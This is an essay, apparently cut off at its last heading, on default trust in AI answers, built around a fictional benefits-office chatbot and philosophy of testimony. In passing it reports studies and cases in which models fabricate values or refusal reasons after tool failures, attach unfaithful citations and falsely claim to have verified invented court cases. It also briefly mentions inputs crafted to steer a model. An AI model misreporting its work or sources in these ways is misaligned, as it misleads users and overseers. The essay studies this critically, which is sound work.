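# Default assumptions and triggers for doubt in assessing the outputs of AI systems

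## What is assumed when an AI answer is accepted

People who use AI systems take most of the output on trust, because there is far more of it than anyone could check. A default assumption is something about a system or its outputs that people rely on without a fresh external check. An external check compares an output with something that does not depend on the system, such as a source document, a measurement or an expert's judgment. People make default assumptions about thermometers and train timetables too. With AI systems, it is hard to know which assumptions are reasonable and what should lead people to reconsider them.

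A fictional benefits office receives 10,000 questions a month, and a language model (a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text) answers them from the office's policy handbook. Staff cannot read 10,000 answers, so they assume that at most 2%, or 200 a month, contain an error that matters to the claimant. One claimant, who gets a housing supplement and has been offered a weekend job, asks whether the wages would reduce her supplement. The model answers that she can earn up to £150 a week before the supplement falls, and cites paragraph 14.3. Nobody at the office has read this answer. If the real limit is £120, she will probably find out months later, from a letter asking for money back.

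Governments already run services like this. In the UK, more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other matters during two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the chatbot's launch in the GOV.UK app that May. Researchers at the Open Data Institute warn that misinformation in answers to such questions could have severe and "likely invisible" effects on the person asking. "Invisible" seems right because the claimant asked without knowing the limit, so £150 and £120 look equally plausible to her.

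### How the answer comes about

A language model produces text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next piece of the training text well. In use, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. At the benefits office, another program first searches the handbook for passages that resemble the question and gives them to the model along with the question (retrieval-augmented generation). The model's answer is a continuation of all that text. The model produces "Paragraph 14.3" by the same process as "yes", and the wording doesn't show whether a phrase comes from the handbook or from patterns in the training text.

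Fluency is weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model gave three wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, though it was told to answer only if it knew. Three popular chatbots, none of them searching the web, each gave a different title for his doctoral dissertation, and all three titles were plausible but wrong.

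Their explanation is statistical. Imagine a test in which a model has to sort statements into valid and invalid, half of each. Kalai and colleagues prove that after the first stage of training a model's errors in generating text are tied to its errors on that test:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of invalid ones) − δ

Here δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and it is usually small. The ratio is also small when there are many possible wrong answers. Each correct birthday, for example, has 364 incorrect alternatives. Spelling follows patterns, so models are good at telling correct spellings from incorrect ones and seldom make spelling mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, and if a fifth of those in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect false answers about at least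 a fifth of birthdays. Later training can reduce such errors. But an earnings limit is more like a birthday than a spelling, while the sentence around it is nearly all pattern, so the sentence reads equally well with the wrong figure.

The handbook passages can help with this if the right passage reaches the model and the model uses it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what happens when the needed information doesn't reach the model. They forced a model (mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash) to look up a value, such as an account balance, and rigged the lookup to return nothing usable. Under a prompt like those in commercial use, 14.1% of responses either gave a value that the lookup could not support or declined for a made-up reason. This never happened when the lookup returned an error message, but the rate was 45.3% when the lookup reported success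 and had "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

Sometimes the system doesn't look anything up. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs of proprietary models in which no tool had run. In 462 of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response, and the surrounding software took the answer and stopped. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes one setup that made unsupported claims although a single tool call would have settled the matter, and another, built on the model Gemma 4, that called the tool in all 512 of its first responses. The fault therefore depends on the combination of model and software. These experiments used artificial tasks and mostly models well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over to the office's system. An office that wants to know whether the system looked something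 up should still check the logs, because the wording of the answer won't show this.

### Six things that have to hold

The £150 answer is safe to send unread only if the handbook has a paragraph 14.3 and that paragraph sets a limit of £150 for someone in the claimant's position. It is easy to overlook whether the limit applies to that person. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) relays a complaint by the tax expert Dan Neidle, first reported in The Times, that GOV.UK Chat gave wrong guidance on income thresholds for tax-free childcare. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes what seems to be the same answer. It reportedly told someone that no upper income limit affected them, when eligibility depends on whether expected adjusted net income is over £100,000. The source material was authoritative, but the answer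 left out the threshold and the service did not ask for the information needed to apply it.

A model can also cite the right passage without having used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished a citation's correctness (the passage supports the sentence) from its faithfulness (the sentence came from the passage), and found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with small models. They let a model answer from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. One model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After "Heath Ledger plays the" was pasted into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave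 the same answer but cited that summary instead. In the model without extra search training, the citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. These figures measure how often a planted phrase moves a citation, which may differ from the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use.

A claimant might not care where the AI got the £150 figure, as long as paragraph 14.3 does give that figure. The office should care, because if the AI took the figure from its training text and added the citation afterwards, it may give the old figure and cite the new paragraph when the limit changes next April.

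Accepting the answer assumes that the 2% error rate applies to this question. That rate presumably came from a trial in which staff marked several hundred answers, so applying it here requires an inference. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher Pollock calls this inference the statistical syllogism: this is an A, As are very probably Bs, so this is a B unless there is evidence to the contrary. But every answer belongs to many classes, and their error rates can differ. This one is both an answer from the office's system and an answer about earnings limits. Suppose that 9,000 of the month's questions are routine and 1% of those answers are wrong, while 1,000 concern changes in earnings and 11% of those are wrong. That makes 90 plus 110 errors in 10,000 answers, or 2%. The office's figure is then accurate overall, but the claimant has an 11% chance of a wrong answer because the question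 is about earnings.

Staff also assume that the model and its settings have not changed since the trial. Pollock calls this kind of assumption temporal projection. In his example, someone standing between two clock towers reads 2:45 on one, turns round, reads 2:45 on the other, and reports that the clocks agree, assuming that the first clock did not jump in the meantime. He thinks people could not reason about the world without presuming some stability. Software is less stable than clocks, because the supplier may replace the model or a colleague may reword its standing instructions. Even small changes around a model can affect its behaviour considerably. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the same Qwen model called its tools in 61% of runs under one interface and 93.5% under another.

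The answer contains no "probably", and it gives a reason. A reader reassured by this assumes that stated confidence and stated reasons carry information about whether the answer is right. That depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in which Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, produced accurate tables from result files and three invented claims about the study's design, all in the same tone. This is one user's account of one session, so it does not show how often this happens. Stated reasons can also mislead. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a system whose tool for fetching account balances returned garbage, and which then replied, "I am not able to access account balances". A member of staff who believed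 that reply would look for a permissions problem.

The trial must have measured what the office wanted to know. Suppose staff gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "the handbook does not settle this". Kalai and colleagues point out that under such scoring, a model that always guesses when unsure will beat an otherwise similar model that signals its uncertainty. An office choosing between the two would have picked the one that guesses. Marking the text alone can also miss what claimants end up doing, which is what matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Language models tested alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

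The last assumption is that nobody has tampered with the inputs or the surroundings. A letter that a claimant uploads could contain text written to steer the model, and someone with editing rights could alter the handbook. The four words that Khan and Bhuyan pasted into a passage were a mild example of tampering. An error rate measured on ordinary questions is of little use here, because an attacker picks the questions. Offices that worry about tampering use red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail.

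### Defeaters and triggers

A person can reasonably hold all six assumptions and still have to give one up later. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. The word "default" has a similar meaning in computer science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that Ray Reiter's default logic of 1980 contains rules that permit a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else one knows.

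A defeater is a reason that removes support for a claim. Pollock distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which show that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence does not support it. In his example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's statement without adding any reason to think that all swans are white, and the original conclusion is justified again.

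At the benefits office, a caseworker opens the current handbook and finds £120 in paragraph 14.3. This rebuts the answer of £150 and supplies the correct one. If she instead notices that the system's copy of the handbook is last year's edition, that undercuts the answer. The £150 may still be correct, since the limit may not have changed, but the old copy no longer supports it. Undercutting defeaters look milder but can do much more damage. The £120 concerns one figure, whereas the old copy removes the support from every answer that drew on it, without showing which are wrong. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the handbook on the caseworker's desk proves to be the outdated one, the £150 answer stands again.

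The old edition may have been in the system since January without anyone noticing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes between a fact that defeats a belief and a person's awareness of that fact, using the example of widgets that look blue under a blue light. An observer who is unaware of the light is not unreasonable in believing that the widgets are blue, but she doesn't know that they are. The office would have been in the same position from January onwards. It needed a trigger, which is an observation that should lead people to re-examine a default assumption. Three complaints about earnings limits in one afternoon might be a trigger. A trigger is weaker than a defeater because the assumption may still hold, in which case the trigger is a false alarm. For example, the complaints may come from people who misread a correct answer.

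### Doubting, checking and relying

In everyday talk, "trusting AI" covers several different things people do with an answer. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognising that a response may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Trust is an attitude towards the system and is distinct from all three.

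Doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it can each occur alone. The claimant may find £150 suspiciously generous, look nothing up, and turn the job down. An auditor may compare the answer with the handbook because it came up in a random sample, without suspecting it or having a decision to make. Or the claimant may take the job without doubting or checking the answer. Combinations are also common. For example, a person may doubt the answer but go ahead anyway because the employer wants to know by five o'clock. An attempt to check can also fail. The claimant might follow the link to paragraph 14.3, see £150, and miss the exception for people under 25 four lines further down.

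Research on the subject has mostly measured the last step, whether people rely on the answer. Of the 18 studies Blanchard and colleagues list, all examine reliance, six also examine verification, and two examine skepticism. If a study measures only reliance and a warning label lowers it, readers can't tell whether people checked more and caught the errors or grew wary and rejected good answers along with bad ones.

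Relying on an answer does not require believing it. Pollock discusses a fair lottery with a million tickets, in which the statistical syllogism seems to show that each ticket will lose, although one must win. He avoids the contradiction by concluding only that any given ticket will very probably lose. The office is in much the same position with its 10,000 answers. If its real error rate is close to 2%, the argument for accepting the £150 answer applies equally well to the 200 or so wrong ones. Staff can send every answer without believing that all of them are right, provided they have decided that about 200 errors a month are acceptable.

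The claimant had no part in that decision, but she also relies on the answer, and her own money is at stake. A disclaimer under the answer would not necessarily shift the responsibility to her. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

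## Whether an AI system deserves belief by default

The ruling against Air Canada settled who was responsible for the chatbot's answer, but not whether the customer had been right to believe it. Philosophers have long debated the same question about believing what other people say. They call this subject testimony, which covers anything a person learns from someone else's word, such as a stranger's directions or her own date of birth.

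### Taking people at their word

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that trust comes first and doubt later. He thought nature gives people complementary tendencies to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them. He reasoned that trust doesn't come from experience, because small children have the least experience and are the easiest to convince. Experience then teaches them whom to doubt.

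Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, defended a similar default in *Content Preservation* (1993). In his view, a person may accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason against it. She needs no evidence that the speaker is reliable and need not be able to explain why she may believe him. Burge reasons that an intelligible message is normally a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to present truths.

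Neither argument applies easily to a language model. Reid's tendency to believe works well because speakers also tend to be truthful, and it is an open question whether training gives a model anything with the same effect. Burge's argument requires a rational source, and intelligible text is weaker evidence of one now that people are not the only ones who can write it.

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker rejects belief by default even when the speaker is a person. She describes the default as a presumptive right to assume, without evidence, that a speaker is trustworthy unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. One argument for this right is that people plainly gain knowledge from testimony but cannot generally confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to assume it. Fricker replies that hearers often can confirm it. She agrees that nobody could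 show testimony in general to be reliable without relying on things learned from others, since children must simply trust people to acquire a language. But a hearer only needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular matter.

Those grounds can come from a track record or from ordinary knowledge of people. Someone who is notoriously inaccurate can still be right about what he had for breakfast, and a reliable person becomes less reliable about a matter she is emotionally involved in. Fricker therefore wants the hearer to assess the speaker throughout the conversation and watch for signs of untrustworthiness.

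The two camps are closer than this makes them sound, because both accept that a reason for doubt can cancel trust. They differ mainly over whether the hearer has to be on the lookout for such reasons. Suppose the claimant notices nothing odd about the £150 answer. For Burge that is enough. For Fricker it counts for something only if the claimant was alert and would probably have noticed a problem. (Whether people do in fact believe by default, as truth-default theory in psychology holds, is a separate question.)

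Fricker's first definition of trustworthiness could apply to a machine, since it mentions neither beliefs nor sincerity. It says that a speaker is trustworthy on an occasion if, were she to assert something then, it would be true. Monitoring a machine for trustworthiness is harder, because monitoring depends on knowing how people go wrong, and few users know anything comparable about language models. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes failures that are uneven and hard to see, so that a system can do well on one task and fail on a neighbouring one without the user noticing.

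Fricker mentions that an observer can also learn from the sounds creatures make by treating the creatures like a barometer. The observer looks for correlations between the sounds and the state of the world, and does not regard the creatures as speakers. Fricker excludes this from testimony and thinks it has very little scope with human language, but it may be the better approach for language models. When staff at the benefits office mark several hundred answers against the handbook, they are doing roughly the same thing as testing a barometer against the weather.

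### Why some assumptions go unchecked

Checking an AI system's answer also means taking something on trust. A caseworker who checks the system's answer of £150 against paragraph 14.3 of her handbook assumes that her copy is current. She could check the copy against the department's website, but then she would be assuming that the website is up to date.

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in the notes published as *On Certainty* (1969) that any test presupposes something it does not check. People may check a story about Napoleon, but they do not check whether every report about him is a forgery. Wittgenstein compared these fixed assumptions to hinges, which must stay in place for the door to turn.

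In *Trust Responsibly*, Ohlhorst defines hinges as propositions that people cannot support without arguing in a circle, and he divides them into cornerstones and rules. Cornerstones are propositions that very many other beliefs presuppose, such as "Everybody has parents," which nearly any biographical fact depends on. Rules determine what counts as evidence for what. His example is that timetables are a reliable source of information about train departures. A railway inspector could test a timetable by standing on the platform, so some people may test a claim that others use as a rule.

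Crispin Wright argued in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004) that people are entitled to trust such presuppositions without evidence, because no inquiry could begin without such entitlements. "Entitlement" is Burge's word, but Wright uses it for a different idea. In Wright's main version, a person is entitled to a presupposition of her inquiry if she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

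An obvious objection is that this notion of entitlement is too permissive. Someone whose inquiries all presuppose that an oracle never errs could claim an entitlement to trust the oracle. Ohlhorst accepts that, as it stands, entitlement could cover any hinge under the right circumstances, and Wright also recognised the problem of separating good hinges from bad ones. To solve this, Ohlhorst would restrict entitlement to the hinges people need in order to exercise intellectual virtues, which for him include fast, automatic abilities as well as slow, controlled reasoning.

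The benefits office doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the assumption that its model is accurate fails Wright's second condition. Staff can test the model against the handbook, which is more secure. The argument about hinges shows that checking has to stop somewhere, but it gives no reason to stop at the model. The case would be harder if no handbook covered the questions the model answered.

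### Five ways of judging a source

If trust in a model needs grounds, the methods people already use on unfamiliar sources are a natural place to look for them. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) considers five such methods, which he had listed years earlier when writing about Wikipedia, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them. He believes a shop's website when it shows that a product is out of stock, and asks whether a chatbot's unconfirmed output deserves even that much belief.

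People believe established sources and discount disreputable ones. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be an authority because it produces text without any concern for truth, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit". A chatbot has a model of how people talk but no independent connection to what they talk about. Magnus expects that a language model trained on chess games and conversations about chess would often play decently, sometimes make illegal moves, and occasionally respond with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

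Magnus considers an objection based on work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model on records of the board game Othello and found good evidence that it had an internal representation of the board. He answers that this model was trained only on game records, while a chatbot's training text also contains the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, any of which might affect the move it recommends. That seems a fair description of the risk, but how often it happens has to be measured.

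Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, since people usually learn the vocabulary and the knowledge together. This connection doesn't hold for a model trained to produce text that resembles expert text.

Checking whether an answer is plausible still works for rejecting answers. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that one of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when the Mona Lisa was painted, and it answered 1802. Anyone who knows that Leonardo was a Renaissance painter would reject that. Plausibility is much less useful for accepting answers. A person's sincere assertion makes a plausible claim more plausible, while a guess adds little, and Magnus argues that a chatbot doesn't distinguish between asserting and guessing.

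Whether a chatbot can assert anything is disputed. *AI assertion* requires that the system's outputs have the function of describing things, and that the people who deal with the system be able to sanction it. Language models given only the first stage of training do not meet the first requirement. The Canadian tribunal imposed sanctions on the airline, so it may be more accurate to think of the airline, or the benefits office, as making the assertion.

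A reader who knows part of a subject can check whether a source gets that part right and, if it does, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", a different sense of the word from the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. The method works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out at the same point as the reader's, but Magnus thinks that a chatbot's reliability on one topic is little evidence of its reliability on another.

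Asking the same chatbot again, or asking another one, helps little, according to Magnus. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access. Magnus also asks why a reader who is going to consult traditional sources anyway should consult the chatbot at all.

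### The James-Rudner-Douglas thesis

Magnus illustrates several of these failures with a rarely used term, the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis". The thesis, named after William James, Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas, is a version of the Argument from Inductive Risk, which is well known in the philosophy of science. Roughly, the argument is that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The abbreviated label appears in only a handful of papers, and the ones Magnus lists are his own.

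The blog post *My last post playing with ChatGPT* (2022) records what ChatGPT said about the thesis in four runs. ChatGPT answered that it had no information when asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, but produced several confident paragraphs when asked about inductive risk first. In one run, it said the thesis was that nobody can determine the truth of a statement with complete certainty. In others, it said the thesis was that truth depends on context, that there are no objective truths, or something that challenges determinism. It named William James every time, along with Norman Rudner and C. D. Broad in one run, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis in another, and Brandon Rudner and Christopher Douglas in a third.

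Someone who knew only the name of the thesis could immediately reject Popper and Lewis, but she wouldn't notice that Brandon Rudner and Christopher Douglas were wrong. If she also knew something about inductive risk and tested ChatGPT on that, it might answer quite well, and she would then trust its made-up claims about the thesis.

The example gives less support to Magnus's point about consulting several sources. Four runs of the same chatbot gave four different accounts of the thesis, so anyone who asked more than once would have had a strong reason to disbelieve all of them. Asking a chatbot the same question again can reveal that it made up an answer, even if getting the same answer each time is little evidence that the answer is true.

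The example is also old. Magnus got these results from ChatGPT 3.5, from its release in late 2022 through 2023, and submitted the paper in November 2023. The results don't directly measure the error rates of systems in 2026. Newer systems may still give a good answer to one question and an invented answer to a related one, and the earlier conversation may still influence whether they invent an answer.

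### Replies to Magnus

An AI system may not need to care about truth to deserve belief. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose employer, Google, builds such systems, side with philosophers who hold that a system can give justified outputs without understanding or intending the truth, so long as it reliably tracks it. Thermometers do this, and so does the shop website that Magnus is content to believe. Magnus's point about bullshit explains why nobody should presume that a chatbot is reliable, but it doesn't show that a given chatbot is unreliable. Judging that requires looking at the chatbot's record.

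Magnus doubts that such a record means much. He argues that a single percentage of true outputs makes no sense, because the rate differs between chatbots, changes when engineers adjust one, and depends on the topic and the wording of the question. The office can reply by limiting the claim to one version of one system that answers claimants' questions about one handbook. Fricker would probably approve, since she expects little from generalisations about testimony as a whole and thinks any illuminating ones will concern particular subjects or types of speaker.

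Narrowing by topic helps, but someone has to decide where each topic begins and ends. Any sensible list would group inductive risk with the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, yet ChatGPT 3.5 could handle only one of them. The office could avoid drawing these boundaries by choosing its trial questions at random from those claimants send. With enough questions, the trial's error rate would be close to the average for the month's 10,000 answers, even if nobody knew which kinds of question caused the errors. This would help the office stay within its limit of 200 errors, but it would be less help to a claimant asking about earnings.

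The trial also has to include whole conversations, because claimants ask follow-up questions. Someone who tested ChatGPT 3.5 with single questions would have seen it properly refuse when asked about the thesis, since it started inventing things only after a question about inductive risk.

Magnus also objected that genuine quotation and citation require consulting sources, which an ordinary database search does better than a language model. Newer systems address this objection because they can look things up. The office's system searches the handbook, so a claimant who opens paragraph 14.3 can rely on the handbook's authority rather than the model's. If she doesn't open it, the system's own reliability still matters. Retrieval may well reduce errors, but measuring by how much requires a trial of the particular system.

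Karnatak and colleagues argue that in high-stakes work, users need not only a citation but also a way to tell whether the source supports the specific claim, see why the system selected it, and challenge the answer if something is wrong. They also hold that a system that is accurate on average is not yet trustworthy if it fails to show its limits in the case at hand. Taken strictly, these requirements would rule out relying on a very accurate system that offered no explanations. That seems too demanding for a question about opening hours, but less so for one about money that a claimant may have to repay.

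### When deference may be rational

The boldest reply to Magnus is that people sometimes ought to defer to an AI system because it is more likely to be right than they are. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls a system an artificial epistemic authority if it is in a substantially better position than the user to get things right in some domain, and the user correctly recognises this. The status is relative to the user, so the office's system might be an authority for the claimant but not for a caseworker who has applied the earnings rules for twenty years.

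On one view, called preemption, an authority's verdict replaces the user's own reasons. The argument for it rests on track records. Suppose the claimant wants to know whether wages of £140 a week would reduce her supplement. The system is right about such yes-or-no questions 98% of the time, her own guesses are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 such questions, they will disagree on 404. The system will be right in 392 (98% × 40% of 1,000) and she will be right in 12 (2% × 60% of 1,000). So when she overrules the system, she has a 97% chance of being wrong.

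The arithmetic works only if she is guessing when she disagrees. If she disagrees because she is under 25 and never mentioned it, the 98% no longer applies to her case. Lange rejects preemption with this sort of problem in mind. An authority's output can leave out reasons that the user has, and a good record may lead users to assume that it reflects everything relevant. Many systems are also opaque, so users who discard their own reasons may get none in return. Lange would have the user add the output to her own reasons and defer by default, unless one of four conditions holds.

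| Reason to withhold deference | How it might arise at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system | The claimant asks about tax, and the trial covered only benefits |
| Evidence points to bias or recurring errors | Several complaints about earnings limits turn out to be justified |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | An experienced caseworker gives the limit as £120 |
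| The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The claimant is under 25 and did not mention it |

All four are defeaters, and when none is present the user defers. For most answers, then, Lange's account has the same result as preemption, and its value depends on whether anyone would notice a defeater. The claimant knows her own age, but she may not know that it matters. She can't see other people's complaints or the scope of the trial, but the office can, so the office would have to do much of the monitoring that Fricker asks of a hearer.

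Lange says his argument supports deference to few current AI systems, because a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to detect defeaters (reasons to doubt an output). His best candidates are narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

### What each side would have to show

Anyone who defends default trust in a system has to show that its error rate is low enough for the stakes, on the questions and in the conversations people actually bring to it. They must also show that the system hasn't changed since it was tested, and that somebody would notice if a defeater appeared. Reid and Burge ask much less of someone listening to a person. Meeting these requirements does seem to satisfy the rule Magnus ends with, adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that nobody should trust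 a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. "We compared several hundred answers with the handbook, and at most 2% were wrong" is such a reason, provided the sample was large enough to support it.

Anyone who defends suspending belief by default has to show that even a good record in a narrow domain is a poor guide to the next answer, or that the errors are too serious to accept at the measured rate. They also need a better alternative, since the claimant still has to decide about the job. Magnus assumes that the internet offers more trustworthy sources than a chatbot. That was plausible in 2023, but it depends on the task and may no longer be true for some tasks. If staff on the office's telephone line gave wrong answers to 4% of callers, sending everyone to the telephone would double the errors.

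Suspending judgment seems the better default for a general chatbot that will answer anything, because nobody can say what its track record covers. The office's system could earn default trust if the office has tested it and answers for the results. The claimant would then be relying on an institution, which is much closer to relying on ordinary testimony than believing a chatbot is. But she can't see whether the office ran the trial, and the answer on its official page would look just as trustworthy to her if it hadn't.

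## What people check and what they let pass

If truth-default theory is correct, a claimant who reads that she can earn £150 a week probably won't wonder whether the figure is right, even though she could look it up.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, developed the theory to explain why people are bad at detecting lies. In his summary, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he writes that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that without such a trigger the idea of doubting them "does not even come to mind". The definition in Levine (2014) covers both a hearer who never considers that the speaker could be lying and one who considers it, finds too little evidence, and goes back to believing. So a claimant who pauses over £150, notices that the answer cites paragraph 14.3, and carries on has returned to the default.

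The theory grew out of experiments in which people tried to tell true messages from lies. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that people in hundreds of these experiments were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. Although the experimenters had warned them to expect lies, they believed more often than they doubted, so they judged true messages more accurately than lies. (Someone who recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies would score 54% on an even mixture.) People rarely get such warnings in ordinary life, and according to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, the theory predicts that without them people will catch almost no lies at the moment they hear them.

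Levine thinks this default is mostly good, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would be impossible if everyone assessed every message.

A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that people weigh whatever information they have, roughly as a statistician would. Levine and Street compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and note that they often predict the same behaviour. So if the claimant accepts the £150, an observer can't tell whether she judged the office's website likely to be right or never considered whether it was.

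Both theories are about lies, but a language model can give a wrong answer without lying. Levine (2026) still applies his to AI in *Automated Trust*, which begins with students who used references that an AI system had made up. In his view, most information is accurate enough and fact-checking is the best way to find out when it isn't, but people don't think about accuracy unless something prompts them to. Extending the theory to AI seems reasonable, since someone who never asks whether a message is false will miss a mistake as easily as a lie.

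### What could make someone doubt an AI answer

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) defines a trigger as any stimulus that prompts suspicion or scepticism, or that turns suspicion into a judgment that a message is deceptive. This definition covers what makes people doubt, which may differ from what should. For example, last year's handbook in the office's system is an excellent reason for doubt, but claimants will never see it.

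Levine's triggers for doubt include an apparent motive to lie, a manner that seems dishonest, a statement the hearer already knows is false, and a warning from someone else. FIS International's blog post *TDT and ABC why those letters matter in investigative interviewing* adds glaring inconsistency or incoherence to his list.

An AI system's answer can set off some triggers for doubt, but not often. A benefits office has no obvious motive to deceive people through its chatbot, although a shop whose chatbot recommends an extended warranty might. The office's chatbot also has no face or voice that could seem dishonest. Its text is usually coherent, so a claimant may only notice a contradiction by asking about a limit twice and getting two different figures. Users are probably most likely to doubt an answer that contradicts something they know, but they mostly ask about things they don't know.

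Many chatbots display a warning that AI can make mistakes, but it is the same under every answer, so it gives no reason to doubt any particular one. Knowing that an answer comes from a machine may not make people doubt it either. Markowitz and colleagues cite research in which recognising the speaker as a well-known politician did not prompt people to consider whether he was telling the truth.

### What users type next

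Records of real conversations show how often people express doubt. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) draws on 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent. The latest conversations date from October 2025.

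A language model classified the users' messages. The claimant's reply would count as checking if she asked "Where does it say that?", as challenging if she wrote "My letter says £120", and as accepting if she asked "Do I have to report the job?", because she has moved on without visible doubt. The analysis left out about a quarter of the answer-reply pairs because the answer contained nothing to check or the reply was unrelated or too ambiguous.

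Of the remaining 368,644 replies, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer. The labels seem fairly accurate, since a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels in samples of 200 each. But nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

The 28.7% doesn't measure how often people verify answers. It misses some checking because the records don't include clicks or outside browsing, so a user who confirms the £150 in the handbook in another window and then asks her next question counts as accepting the answer. Biswas and Lin also excluded answers that nobody replied to, which leaves out a claimant who reads £150 and closes the page. On the other hand, every reply labelled as checking put a question back to the chatbot, which only gets another answer from the same system. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its invented court cases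 were real would therefore count as having checked.

Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged the AI's output in at least 70% of those exchanges. That group included 14.0% of the conversations that opened with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those about writing. This may be because users can easily see that a program still doesn't run, whereas a wrong earnings limit causes no trouble until a letter arrives.

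Doubting one answer may do little to make a user doubt the next. Users who had just expressed doubt were 25.5 percentage points more likely to express it again at the next exchange, but most of this gap came from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the gap shrank to between −2.9 and +7.6 points, depending on the method. It is unclear from the data whether the differences between conversations lie in the users, the topics or the quality of the answers.

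The answers gave users little to check against. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of them appealed to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a written web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In a small audit, only 67% of the apparent appeals to authority were genuine, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. The collections may also have lost links that users could see at the time. Perplexity, a search service, normally displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a written address.

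Biswas and Lin found that an answer's wording only weakly predicted what the user would do next. After adjusting for topic, length and model, they found that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty and 83% higher when it declined part of the request. Users also challenged answers more often in both cases. These were ordinary conversations, not an experiment, so the wording may not have caused the doubt. A hard question, for example, might lead the chatbot to express uncertainty and also make the user less certain.

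### What users say they do

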